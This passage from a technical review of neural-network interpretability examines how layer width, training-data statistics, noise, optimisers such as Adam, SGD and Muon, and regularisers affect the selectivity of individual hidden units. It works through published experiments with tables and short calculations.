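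If each class were assigned one unit at random at the start of training, such accidents would become less common as the layer widened. With 10 classes and 40 units, the chance that a given class shares its unit with another would be 1 − (39/40)⁹, or about 20%. With 160 units it would be about 5%, and with 640 units about 1%. The decline would be smooth, without a sudden change at one unit per class.

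### Width and size in recent models

Counts and proportions also moved in opposite directions in newer work. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learned addition modulo 31 with between 32 and 2,048 units in the first hidden layer. As the layer widened, the effective number of units taking part in the computation rose from 30 to 332, while their share of the layer fell from 94% to 16%. These figures measure participation rather than selectivity, but any count of units could rise while its share of the layer falls.

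In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied much larger networks, with language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of units in two separately trained models that are each other's best match when both models receive the same inputs. Their number grew as the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all units is about 40% as large. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no trend with size.

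The Rosetta neurons became more selective in larger models, while the rest did not. For vision models, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that activated a unit most showed a single visual feature. Like a precision score, this test has the weakness that it uses only a unit's strongest responses. For language models, they measured how strongly a unit's outgoing weights favoured a few words or word pieces, which doesn't measure how selectively the unit activates.

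*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), an earlier paper, may be consistent with their result despite seeming to contradict it. In 1,000 randomly chosen neurons from language models of each size, the difference between a neuron's responses to its best feature and its responses in general was smaller in larger models. A random sample would consist mostly of units that aren't Rosetta neurons, which Dravid and colleagues also found to be unselective.

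Neither study isolates width, because larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. Jermyn and colleagues fixed the number of features in their toy models, so wider layers had more units per feature. Dravid and colleagues propose that larger models use their extra units partly to separate the most important features more cleanly and partly to represent rarer ones. If so, the toy results on width may not carry over to language models, because widening the layers wouldn't necessarily relieve the shortage of units.

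### A grid of classes and widths

The closest existing design is in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025). The networks computed logical formulas that are true if at least one clause is true, and a clause is true if all four of its inputs are on. The researchers varied the number of clauses and the number of hidden units together. They then split each unit into two or four, dividing its incoming connections among the new units so that the number of nonzero weights stayed the same.

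With eight clauses and eight units, test accuracy was 78.7%. Splitting the units in two raised it to 99.4% when the inputs of each clause stayed together and to 88.7% when the split was random. The gains from splitting were generally larger with more clauses and smaller with more units. In image classification with nested subsets of 100 classes, the gains held up better when classes and units increased together than when only the units did. This suggests the ratio of clauses or classes to units matters for accuracy.

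Kong and colleagues measured how much of the layer's capacity each clause had to itself, using the lengths and angles of weight patterns. These stay the same if the whole layer is rotated, so their result doesn't show that the ratio matters for selective units. The split also restricts which inputs a unit can receive. Networks with as many units and weights but overlapping inputs generally did worse, so the number of units alone doesn't explain the gains.

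A grid for selective units could cross three numbers of classes with three widths. The cells show units per class.

| | 40 units | 160 units | 640 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 40 classes | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 160 classes | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right keeps the ratio at four while both numbers increase sixteenfold. If only the ratio matters, the share of selective units should be the same in all three cells. In a regression, this can be written as

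log-odds that a unit is selective = a + b × log(width) + c × log(classes)

If only the ratio matters, c = −b. If only width matters, c = 0, and if only the number of classes matters, b = 0. Earlier results had peaks, so a straight line may fit badly, but comparing cells along the diagonal doesn't depend on the formula.

| Hypothesis | More units, same classes | More classes, same units | Along the diagonal |
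|---|---|---|---|
| A shortage of units forces sharing | Share of selective units rises, at least up to one unit per class | Share falls | No change |
| Spare units remove the need for selective ones | Share falls | Share rises | No change |
| Classes share units by accident | Sharing declines smoothly | Sharing increases | Almost no change (20% to 22% of classes share) |
| Width acts only by changing how training goes | Share changes | No change | Same change as from adding units |
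| Only the number of classes matters | No change | Share changes | Same change as from adding classes |

The generated data from 2018 would suit this experiment if each class were given 50 of the 500 positions at random instead of a separate block. With 160 classes, separate blocks would have only about three positions each. Random selection lets every class keep 50 positions, and any two classes share about five however many classes there are. The output pattern can stay at 50 units throughout, which keeps the output layer constant. A second version with one-hot outputs would show whether the results extend to ordinary classifiers.

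To keep the measure comparable, the experimenter could test each class against nine others chosen at random, with the same number of test items per class. A unit still has more classes to match by luck when there are 160, so each cell needs its own baseline with shuffled labels. The number of examples per update should be the same in every cell, and each cell should include several learning rates, because a rate that suits 40 units may not suit 640. The experiment should also include a second activation function. In the theory of wide networks presented in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024), the activation function largely determines the kind of code. Linear networks develop a graded code, whereas nonlinear ones develop redundant or sparse codes.

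If the counts vary as much between seeds as they did in 2018, 20 networks per cell would give each mean count a standard error of about one unit. This would require 180 networks for each combination of learning rate, activation function and output code. Gale, Martin and Bowers trained 1,290 for the dropout comparison alone.

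## Do the statistics of the training data matter?

Several researchers have expected selective units to be most useful for arbitrary tasks, in which similar inputs need unrelated outputs. Learning people's names is an example, because people who look alike can have quite different names. *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* (Vankov and Bowers, 2017) explains the reasoning. A distributed code usually represents similar items with similar patterns of activity, which helps if the items share an output. If they need different outputs, the network has to keep their patterns apart. Two patterns are furthest apart when they have no active units in common, and giving each item its own unit achieves this for every pair using the fewest units.

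Earlier results on whether networks learn selective units were mixed. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units to link 20 words to 20 random meanings. Removing a hidden unit usually made the network slightly worse at several words instead of making it fail completely on one, which suggests a distributed code. In 1995 Berkeley trained a network on logic problems and found hidden units that responded to single parts of a problem, such as the connective "or".

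### Random patterns and photographs of faces

In their first simulation, Vankov and Bowers trained networks with 500 input units and 50 output units on 100, 500 or 1,000 pairs of random binary patterns. They also varied the size of the hidden layer and the share of input units that were on (20% to 80%). They ran each of the 36 conditions ten times. No unit in the 360 networks had a B-sel above 0.3 for any item, whether selectively on or off.

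Random patterns are a weak test of the argument because no two of them are much more alike than any other two. When 80% of the inputs are on, any two patterns overlap a lot, but every pair overlaps by about the same amount, and a hidden unit can cancel that common part with its bias.

The second simulation had 50 classes of ten items each, and all the items in a class shared a random output pattern. Vankov and Bowers derived the items in each class from a prototype. They set the cosine similarity between prototypes to either 0.2 or 0.8, and did the same for the similarity between items in a class. Cosine similarity is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If the items differ from their prototypes at random, the similarity between items of different classes is roughly the product of these two values. The gap between within-class and between-class similarity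 then ranges from 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64 in the most systematic condition to 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 in the most arbitrary one. Despite this wide range, again no unit scored above 0.3. Because of B-sel's floor, this result can't show whether selectivity differed between conditions below the point of full separation.

The third simulation used 400 greyscale photographs of faces, ten for each of 40 people. In the one-to-one condition, every photograph had its own random output pattern. In the many-to-one condition, all ten photographs of a person shared one. The networks had 500 hidden units, and training stopped at the same error in both conditions. The many-to-one networks learned an average of six localist codes for particular people, while the one-to-one networks had no localist units. In one many-to-one run, 16 units scored above 0.3 and nine above 0.5.

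The one-to-one condition comes closest to testing the original claim, since photographs of the same face look alike and the network had to give each a different output. Learning to do this took about 130,000 training trials, compared with 23,000 in the many-to-one condition, yet no unit responded selectively to a single photograph. A unit that responded to all ten photographs of one person would have a score near zero for each photograph, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers also scored these networks by person. Some of the difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the kind of selectivity the researchers tested for.

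Vankov and Bowers concluded that arbitrary mappings create only a weak pressure towards localist codes, much weaker than the pressure from co-active items in their recall experiments. They couldn't explain why selective units appeared for people's faces but not for the classes of random patterns. They pointed out that greyscale pixels, unlike the random patterns, take continuous values. But photographs differ from random patterns in many other ways, and when Martin later compared binary with continuous random data, the continuous data produced only slightly higher selectivity.

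### Classes whose members are more or less alike

Martin thought arbitrariness might have affected selectivity in these simulations without B-sel detecting it, so he repeated the second simulation with max-info, which also registers partial separation. Each dataset had ten classes of 50 items, with each item a list of 500 numbers and a separate output unit for each class. He set the similarity within and between classes to low (about 0.5), medium (0.73) or high (0.85). His method couldn't make items more similar to other classes than to their own, which left six combinations. He trained 180 networks on each combination, with 10 to 500 hidden units, and all reached 100% accuracy.

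| Similarity within classes | Similarity between classes | Mean max-info | Mean epochs | Share of items that activate a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.81 | 306 | 83% |
| Medium | Low | 0.74 | 323 | 84% |
| High | Medium | 0.73 | 356 | 87% |
| High | High | 0.65 | 435 | 89% |
| Medium | Medium | 0.63 | 386 | 87% |
| Low | Low | 0.58 | 377 | 87% |

In the bottom three rows, items of the same class are hardly more alike than items of different classes, so the task is close to arbitrary. These rows have the lowest selectivity, the opposite of what the original argument would suggest. Martin describes the last column as broadly consistent with Plaut and McClelland's expectation that arbitrary tasks produce sparser activity, but in his results the most systematic data produced the sparsest units.

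In the second experiment, Martin used a single dataset whose classes differed in how similar their members were to one another. Average similarity within a class ranged from about 0.45 for the most varied classes to about 0.95 for the most uniform. For each class, he subtracted its similarity to other classes from its similarity within the class, then averaged the max-info of all the units that preferred that class. Across the ten classes, the rank correlation between this difference and the average max-info was 0.99, so the two orderings differed by at most a swap of two neighbouring classes. Over a quarter of all units preferred the most uniform class.

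A network could recognise a class without having a unit that preferred it. One network had only nine working hidden units, none of which preferred classes 2, 4, 5 or 7, but it classified every item correctly. Class 2 did not have the highest or lowest activations in any unit, so the network presumably recognised it from a combination of intermediate activations.

The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence about training than it looks. Suppose the 50 members of a class are identical. Any unit, trained or untrained, gives all of them the same activation. A threshold just below that activation has a hit rate of 1, and its specificity is the share of other items that fall below it. If the class's activation ranks at random among those of the other items, max-info for that class is 0.5 on average. If the 50 members' activations are instead scattered at random among those of the 450 other items,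 max-info is only about 0.09. A uniform class can therefore score much higher without any learning, and only the same measurement on untrained networks could show how much training adds.

### Shuffled labels and a four-pixel clue

Martin then trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST. To make some classes arbitrary, he pooled the images of two, five or eight digits and gave each image a random label from that group. In a separate experiment, he made classes more systematic by choosing four pixels at the top edge of the image for each class and turning them fully on in every image of that class. The networks had four hidden layers with 48, 100 or 500 units in total, and he trained ten of each size per dataset.

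| Change to MNIST | Classes changed | Training accuracy | Mean epochs | Mean max-info | Share of items that activate a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | None | 100% | 1,110 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Shuffled labels | 2 | 95% | 2,334 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Shuffled labels | 5 | 77% | 2,304 | 0.42 | 52% |
| Shuffled labels | 8 | 60% | 3,063 | 0.29 | 47% |
| Added clue | None | 100% | 701 | 0.52 | 70% |
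| Added clue | 2 | 100% | 631 | 0.57 | 69% |
| Added clue | 5 | 100% | 557 | 0.60 | 69% |
| Added clue | 8 | 100% | 373 | 0.57 | 72% |
| Added clue | All 10 | 100% | 281 | 0.55 | 74% |

(The two experiments have separate baselines because the first used 60,000 images and the second used 10,000.)

Shuffling steadily reduced selectivity. It also reduced the share of items that activate a unit, which this time fits Plaut and McClelland's expectation. With eight shuffled classes, about 4,000 of the 6,500 units preferred one of the two digits that kept their labels.

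However, some of these networks hadn't learned the task. With eight shuffled classes, the networks with 500 units memorised every label, but those with 48 units were only 34% accurate. A network that recognised the two unshuffled digits perfectly and guessed the rest would be about 30% accurate. Martin also measured selectivity only on correctly classified images, so for the small networks he used a small and unusual part of the data. If he averaged over units, as in his other experiments, 77% of the units came from the large networks, so failed learning can't explain most of the drop. He could have settled this by reporting the 500-unit networks separately.

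Adding a clue gives better evidence of a training pressure. The clue is only four of 784 pixels, which hardly change the activation of a unit with random weights, so the untrained baseline should be nearly the same for all five datasets. But the networks learned to use the clue, and units were more selective for classes that had one than for classes that didn't. Only 12 of about 30,000 units completely separated a class from the others, and each of the 12 did so for a class with a clue.

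Average selectivity peaked with five clues and then fell, though it stayed above the baseline. Martin couldn't explain this. One possibility is that clean clues make a unit's responses tidier without devoting the unit to one class. A unit that responds equally to k of the ten classes, and not at all to the others, has a max-info of 1 − (k − 1)/9. For five classes this is 0.56, about the average in networks where every class had a clue. Those networks also had the units that responded to the most items, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

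Cosine similarity barely reflected either change. In ordinary MNIST, the difference between within-class and between-class similarity ranges from −0.004 to 0.006 across the digits, and adding clues left it practically unchanged. Cosine similarity works as a measure of how systematic a task is when the patterns are generated, but a better measure for image tasks would have to count the features a network can learn to use.

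### Why arbitrary tasks had less selective units

The original argument was about items, but Martin measured selectivity for classes. A unit in the first hidden layer adds up weighted inputs, so it can respond to a whole class only if the members share something a weighted sum can detect. The members of an arbitrary class share little or nothing, so the network has to memorise them separately or in small groups, and a unit that responds to one such group has a low hit rate for the class.

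Martin's second experiment shows this pattern. Units that preferred the least systematic class responded to under 25% of all items, while units that preferred the most uniform classes responded to over 80%. An arbitrary task could therefore lower class selectivity and still raise item selectivity. Vankov and Bowers found no item-selective units, but they looked only for very strong selectivity, so the original claim could still hold for weaker item selectivity.

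Martin suggests that systematic tasks might have more selective units simply because they are easier. Training times only partly support this. Among the three nearly arbitrary datasets in his first experiment, the one that took longest to learn had the highest selectivity. Each additional set of clues made MNIST faster to learn, but selectivity rose and then fell. In the second experiment, the same networks learned all ten classes with the same number of weight updates, although a network may still learn its easy classes first.

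His stopping rule makes this hard to resolve. Training ended when the loss fell below 0.01 or stopped improving, so the networks with clues for every class trained for 281 epochs and those without clues for 701. If selectivity keeps growing late in training, stopping earlier would lower it in the easiest conditions, and this alone could produce the peak at five clues. Training every network for the same number of epochs would test this.

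### A feature that every member shares

*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* tested shared features more directly, using generated classes. Local codes disappeared once Gale, Martin and Bowers randomly switched off about 40% of each class's 50-bit block, even though the block was still nearly twice as dense as the rest of the input (60% of bits on, compared with 33%). They conclude that the network is then under no pressure to learn local codes, and that such codes depend on features that don't vary within a class.

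The criterion for a local code probably contributes to this result. A unit that counts the active bits in one class's block would give every member of the class a score of 50 when the block is intact. The highest of the 450 non-members should score about 27, which leaves a gap of 23. With 40% of the block switched off, members score 30 and the gap shrinks to about three. Any influence from the other 450 bits could then close the gap and make B-sel negative, even if the unit still carried a lot of information about the class. So the networks may have continued to learn units based on the blocks after those units stopped counting as local codes.

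The same calculation fits another of their results. Many more local codes appeared when they made the random bits sparser, with one in nine on instead of one in three. With the sparser bits, the highest count among non-members would be about 13, so the gap widens to 37.

Local codes were also more common when each class had fewer training examples. Gale, Martin and Bowers suggest that a shortcut is more efficient for a small class. They also note that a few items are more likely to share an irrelevant feature by chance, as when every photograph of a tank happens to have a blue sky. But they measured selectivity on the training items, and B-sel can fall but not rise as items are added, so units could also meet the criterion more easily for smaller classes.

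Their results suggest that a network trained to tell dogs from cats should have more selective units than one trained to sort the same photographs into two random mixtures. Martin ran a similar experiment with shuffled digits and got the expected result.

### Noise in the inputs

Switching off parts of a block is a kind of noise, and it reduced the number of local codes. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) report what looks like the opposite effect. They added random noise to the inputs during training, and hidden units became sparsely active and specialised in high-variance features of the data. They show that noisy training has the same effect as adding three terms to the loss. When networks learned to reconstruct noisy photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, units developed receptive fields (the patterns of light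 and dark that a unit responds to) like those of neurons in the visual system.

A simplified case shows why noise might favour high-variance features. Suppose a network reconstructs a feature with mean zero and variance v from an input that contains added noise of variance σ². It multiplies the noisy value by a gain g, so the expected squared error is

error = (1 − g)²v + g²σ²

The best gain is v/(v + σ²). With that gain, representing the feature lowers the error by v²/(v + σ²) compared with ignoring it. For two features with variances of 4 and 0.25, the reductions without noise are 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16 to 1. With noise of variance 1, they are 3.2 and 0.05, a ratio of 64 to 1. Noise therefore reduces the benefit of representing weak features by a much larger proportion than strong ones.

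Thresholds can explain the sparsity. Suppose a feature is present in one input out of ten. A threshold above most of the noise lets a unit pass on noise from about one of those inputs instead of all ten, but the unit then misses faint examples of the feature. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, negative starting biases led to more monosemantic units, which suggests that such thresholds can also make units respond to a single feature.

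Bricken and colleagues report that noise produced sparse activity across many tasks, datasets, architectures and activation functions. *Noise Transforms Feed-Forward Networks into Sparse Coding Networks* (2023), apparently an earlier version of the same work, also reports that networks stayed sparse when training continued without noise. The sparsity is therefore unlikely to be just an immediate response to noisy inputs.

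The conflict with the block experiment is smaller than it seems. Gale, Martin and Bowers damaged the feature that defined a class, which made it harder to meet their requirement that the class be completely separated. Bricken and colleagues added noise unrelated to any class, and their main result concerns sparsity and features. An edge at one angle may appear in images of every class, so a sparse unit that detects it can be highly selective for the edge and still have a max-info near zero for any class. A fair comparison would add both kinds of noise to the same data and measure both kinds of selectivity on clean inputs.

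### Which values occur together

A different theory starts from the constraints that neurons' firing rates can't be negative and that firing uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), by Whittington and colleagues, argued that under these constraints the best code represents statistically independent variables in separate units. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), by Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, found that full independence isn't necessary. Whether the best code uses separate units depends mostly on whether the variables can take their extreme values in every combination.

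They call a unit modular if its activity depends on at most one variable. This is a kind of feature selectivity, but the feature can be graded, such as position. Their basic network has to reconstruct its input variables exactly through a linear hidden layer with no negative activations. The best code is the one that does this with the lowest sum of average squared activity and a penalty on squared weights.

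Take two variables, s₁ and s₂, that have mean zero, are uncorrelated and range from −1 to 1. Two modular units have the activations s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where the 1 is the smallest bias that keeps them from going negative. A mixed unit has the activation s₁ + s₂ + b, where b has to cancel the lowest value that s₁ + s₂ ever takes. The average squared activities are

two modular units: var(s₁) + var(s₂) + 1² + 1²

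one mixed unit: var(s₁) + var(s₂) + b²

The variances are the same in both codes, so the mixed unit uses less energy when b² is below 2. If the variables sometimes equal −1 together, b has to be 2 and the modular units use less energy. If the variables never reach their lowest values together, a smaller bias is enough and the mixed unit can use less. If negative activations were allowed, neither code would need a bias and both would use the same amount of energy.

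Three invented datasets illustrate this. In the third, s₁ and s₂ have the same sign 80% of the time, and the equal-weight mixed unit with the lowest penalty is based on s₁ − s₂ instead of s₁ + s₂.

| Values of (s₁, s₂) in the data | Correlation | Bias of the mixed unit | Energy, mixed | Energy, two modular units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners (±1, ±1), equally often | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1), equally often | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
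| All four corners, same sign 80% of the time | 0.6 | 2 | 4.8 | 4 |

The variables are uncorrelated in the first two datasets, but mixed units are more efficient only in the second, where the corners are missing. In the third, the variables are clearly dependent, but modular units are still more efficient because every corner occurs.

Dorrell and colleagues prove a general condition for any finite dataset. For two variables with mean zero, each with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest, the best code is modular if and only if every mixture with nonzero weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

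(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × average(s₁s₂) > (w₁ × lowest s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest s₂)²

If one mixture breaks the inequality, the best code contains at least some mixed units, regardless of the size of the weight penalty. Correlations enter the inequality through its second term, but they can't break it if the data include every corner.

To test the theory, the researchers built a dataset in which removing a single data point changed the best code from modular to mixed. They also generated many datasets, found the best code for each, and measured the angle between the most mixed unit's weights and the nearest variable. The inequalities correctly predicted which codes would be modular, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

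Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern, although the proof doesn't cover them. In one task, an image had a single active pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. The hidden units used ReLU, and training penalised both activity and large weights. When region and position were independent, hidden units specialised in one or the other, but not if these constraints were removed. Removing the corner combinations of region and position from the data made the units much more mixed, whereas removing the diagonal combinations did not. For the same amount of dependence between region and position, correlations that left all the corners in place caused less mixing than removing corners did. An autoencoder and a network trained on more complex images gave similar results.

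These experiments are a good model for work on training data because they change which combinations occur while matching the overall dependence between variables. However, the theory describes the most efficient possible code, and training may stop at another one, especially when it includes no explicit penalty on activity. The measure of modularity in the nonlinear networks also depends on how much information a unit carries about each variable, so a unit that responds to five of the nine regions could count as perfectly modular without being selective for any single region.

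More recent results suggest that the dimension of the input matters, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) studied networks that had to behave differently in different contexts. Specialised groups of units emerged only when the input was low-dimensional, and they did so without any constraint on the network's wiring. This might help explain Vankov and Bowers's contrast, since random patterns of 500 bits vary in far more directions than photographs of faces. But the photographs produced selective units only when photographs of the same person shared an output, so low-dimensional input can't have been enough.

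## Do the learning rule, the optimiser and the regulariser matter?

When Martin couldn't reproduce the selective units of the original recall networks, Vankov suggested that the result might depend on the optimiser, the procedure that turns the error signal into changes in the weights. This is plausible because changing the learning rate alone changed how selective the units were in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues. Some optimisers also treat the directions that correspond to single units in a layer differently from all other directions.

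### A two-weight update

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, m, and of its squared gradient, v:

change in weight = −learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

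Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first update, after Adam corrects for its averages starting at zero, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore changes by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.96 and 0.28, and the learning rate is 0.1. If we turn the axes by about 16 degrees so that the first axis points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (1, 0), and both methods take a step of (−0.1, 0). The table shows that step in the original axes.

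| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step calculated on the original axes | (−0.096, −0.028) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Step calculated on the turned axes | (−0.096, −0.028) | (−0.096, −0.028) |

Gradient descent takes the same step whichever axes are used, while Adam's step depends on them. A linear layer, like the one in the basic toy model of feature superposition, works equally well in any rotation, so gradient descent doesn't favour single units there. Adam might, but this calculation doesn't show that it makes features line up with units, since its first step here runs diagonally between the axes.

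Most hidden layers in experiments on selectivity are nonlinear. A ReLU or sigmoid acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes special whichever optimiser is used, so the optimiser's effect is easier to isolate in a linear part of a network.

### Large activations in language models

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied such a part, the residual stream of a transformer (the design behind most current language models). The residual stream is a list of numbers for each word or word piece. Every layer reads from it and adds to it through linear maps, so no coordinate should be special. But Tim Dettmers had found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model in which a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates.

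To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis across the coordinates for one word at a time:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (average of (x − mean)²)²

If features point in random directions, the activations should have a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a bell curve. If only one coordinate out of 1,000 is nonzero, kurtosis is about 998. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but rotating them at random reduced it to almost exactly 3.

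They then tested possible causes one at a time, beginning with layer normalisation. This step rescales the stream before it enters a layer, using a separate learned scale for each coordinate. A version with one scale for all coordinates performed just as well and still had the outliers.

Another possible cause was rounding error, because limited numerical precision might favour putting large and small values in different coordinates. However, rotating the trained model changed its loss less than changing the seed does. The researchers also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and both performed as well as the original. When all the layers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared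 from those coordinates too.

The special axes are therefore those in which the network stores its weights, and Adam rescales updates along them. Elhage and colleagues consider Adam the most likely cause, but they did not prove it, because they ruled out alternatives without changing the optimiser.

In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus changed the optimiser. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, which adds a share of earlier updates to each new one. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but its kurtosis never rose, so the difference holds whether the runs are compared at equal steps or at equal loss.

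Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimisers on a 130-million-parameter model. RMSProp rescales each weight's update as Adam does but doesn't average the gradients. OrthoAdam, their own method, rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step and rotates it back. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
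|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times as many steps) | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum (8 times as many steps) | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam is the best comparison with Adam. It changes only the axes along which Adam works, so the two models have the same number of updates and nearly the same perplexity.

Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers, the kind that rescale each weight's updates separately, the primary cause of the outliers. But all the models in that table also used a single normalisation scale. Their other runs show that this matters:

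| Normalisation | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (one scale per coordinate) | 244.7 | 188.4 |
| Simpler version, one scale per coordinate | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| Simpler version, a single scale | 140.0 | 3.0 |

Removing only the separate scales or replacing only Adam leaves kurtosis high. Making both changes removes the outliers. The earlier test of layer normalisation therefore showed only that outliers can occur without it when Adam is used. A factorial design would have revealed this interaction.

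(These models also used a modified attention mechanism that lets part of a layer ignore all the words. With ordinary attention, OrthoAdam and a single scale, kurtosis was 323. In two models where the researchers measured the first position separately, most of this effect was there.)

### Outliers are not selective units

Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were large whatever the text. A coordinate that outputs 100 for every word has a class selectivity index of 0, yet it raises the kurtosis for every word. Kurtosis in these studies compares coordinates for one input, so it is closer to a measure of sparsity than of selectivity. The results show that an optimiser can give some units much larger activations than others, but not that it makes them respond to one thing. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with the outlier coordinates, which would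 be more relevant to selectivity.

Recent work mostly treats the outliers as a practical problem because they make it harder to store a model's numbers in fewer bits. *S2D* (2026) reviews evidence that making Adam less adaptive reduces the outliers and describes their size as a preventable by-product of the optimiser.

Muon, a newer optimiser, should not favour single coordinates in this way, because it computes each update from the gradient of a whole weight matrix. If the gradient matrix is G = USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains their strengths, Muon's update is approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal. Rotating the gradient to QG rotates the update to QUVᵀ, so the update doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

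Muon could still affect selectivity by changing what a network learns first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that Muon learns all features at the same rate, while SGD learns them one by one, starting with the strongest. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Muon and Adam both did well on common classes, but Muon did better on rare ones. If training stops early, a comparison might therefore find more units for rare classes with Muon only because the network trained with the other optimiser hasn't learned those classes yet.

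### Four optimisers on handwritten digits

Park (2022) measured selectivity directly in an undergraduate thesis, *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, which compares SGD with three adaptive optimisers on MNIST. The basic network had one layer of 256 sigmoid units and trained for 30 passes through the data with 50 images per update. Park tried five learning rates for each optimiser, kept the one that gave the highest accuracy, and ran each condition three times.

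The thesis measures selectivity with the class selectivity index and sparsity with Hoyer's formula, which gives 0 when all N units are equally active and 1 when only one is active:

sparsity = (√N − sum of activations / √(sum of squared activations)) / (√N − 1)

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Sparsity | Mean index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.1 | 97.7% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Adam | 0.001 | 98.1% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
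| Adadelta | 1.0 | 98.2% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Adagrad | 0.1 | 98.1% | 0.61 | 0.65 |

All three adaptive optimisers produced more selective units than SGD, but the difference between Adagrad and Adam was far larger than the difference between Adam and SGD. Adam and Adagrad both rescale each weight's updates, so this rescaling can't explain most of the variation.

The learning rates might explain more of it. Adagrad divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far, so its first update changes each weight by about the learning rate, as Adam's does. But Park used a learning rate 100 times as high for Adagrad as for Adam. If an image has 100 white pixels, a change of 0.1 in each of their weights could shift a hidden unit's input by 10, enough to push a sigmoid almost to 0 or 1. This would also fit Park's observation that selectivity started high and fell with Adagrad,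 but started low and rose with the other three optimisers.

The other factors that Park varied often had different effects with different optimisers. Increasing the number of hidden layers from one to four raised the mean index from 0.39 to 0.58 with Adam but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.43 with Adagrad, although Adagrad's accuracy also fell to 68%. Wider layers had a higher index with Adam but a lower one with SGD.

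Within SGD, several of Park's results fit a single explanation. The thesis cites a formula for how much random variation between batches disturbs training:

noise = learning rate / (1 − momentum) × (training images / images per update − 1)

Applying it to Park's settings gives a consistent pattern.

| SGD setting | Noise | Mean index |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images per update | 6 | Lowest of the batch sizes |
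| Basic settings | 120 | 0.33 |
| Momentum of 0.9 | 1,200 | Higher |
| Learning rate of 1 to 10 | 1,200 to 12,000 | Highest of the learning rates |
| 1 image per update | 6,000 | Higher |
| 1 image per update, momentum of 0.9 | 60,000 | Below the basic settings |
| Momentum of 0.999 | 120,000 | Drops |

Selectivity seems to rise with noise up to a point and then fall. Park also suspects that fluctuations during training matter, but the settings differ in other ways. Because every network made 30 passes through the data, those trained on one image per update made 1.8 million updates, while those trained on 1,000 images per update made 1,800. A network might be more selective just because it made more updates.

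The thesis uses one easy dataset, with three runs per condition and no untrained networks for comparison. Park acknowledges that the index can mislead. Scoring the same networks with B-sel or max-info would help show whether Adagrad's units separated the digits.

### Penalties and accidental overlaps

A regulariser, a penalty that training adds to the loss, can also favour single units. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. For a feature whose pattern has length 1, this penalty is 1 if the feature uses one unit, but 10 if it spreads evenly over 100 units at 0.1 each. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so squared penalties don't favour single units on their own. They can do so if activations must be non-negative, as in Dorrell and colleagues' theory.

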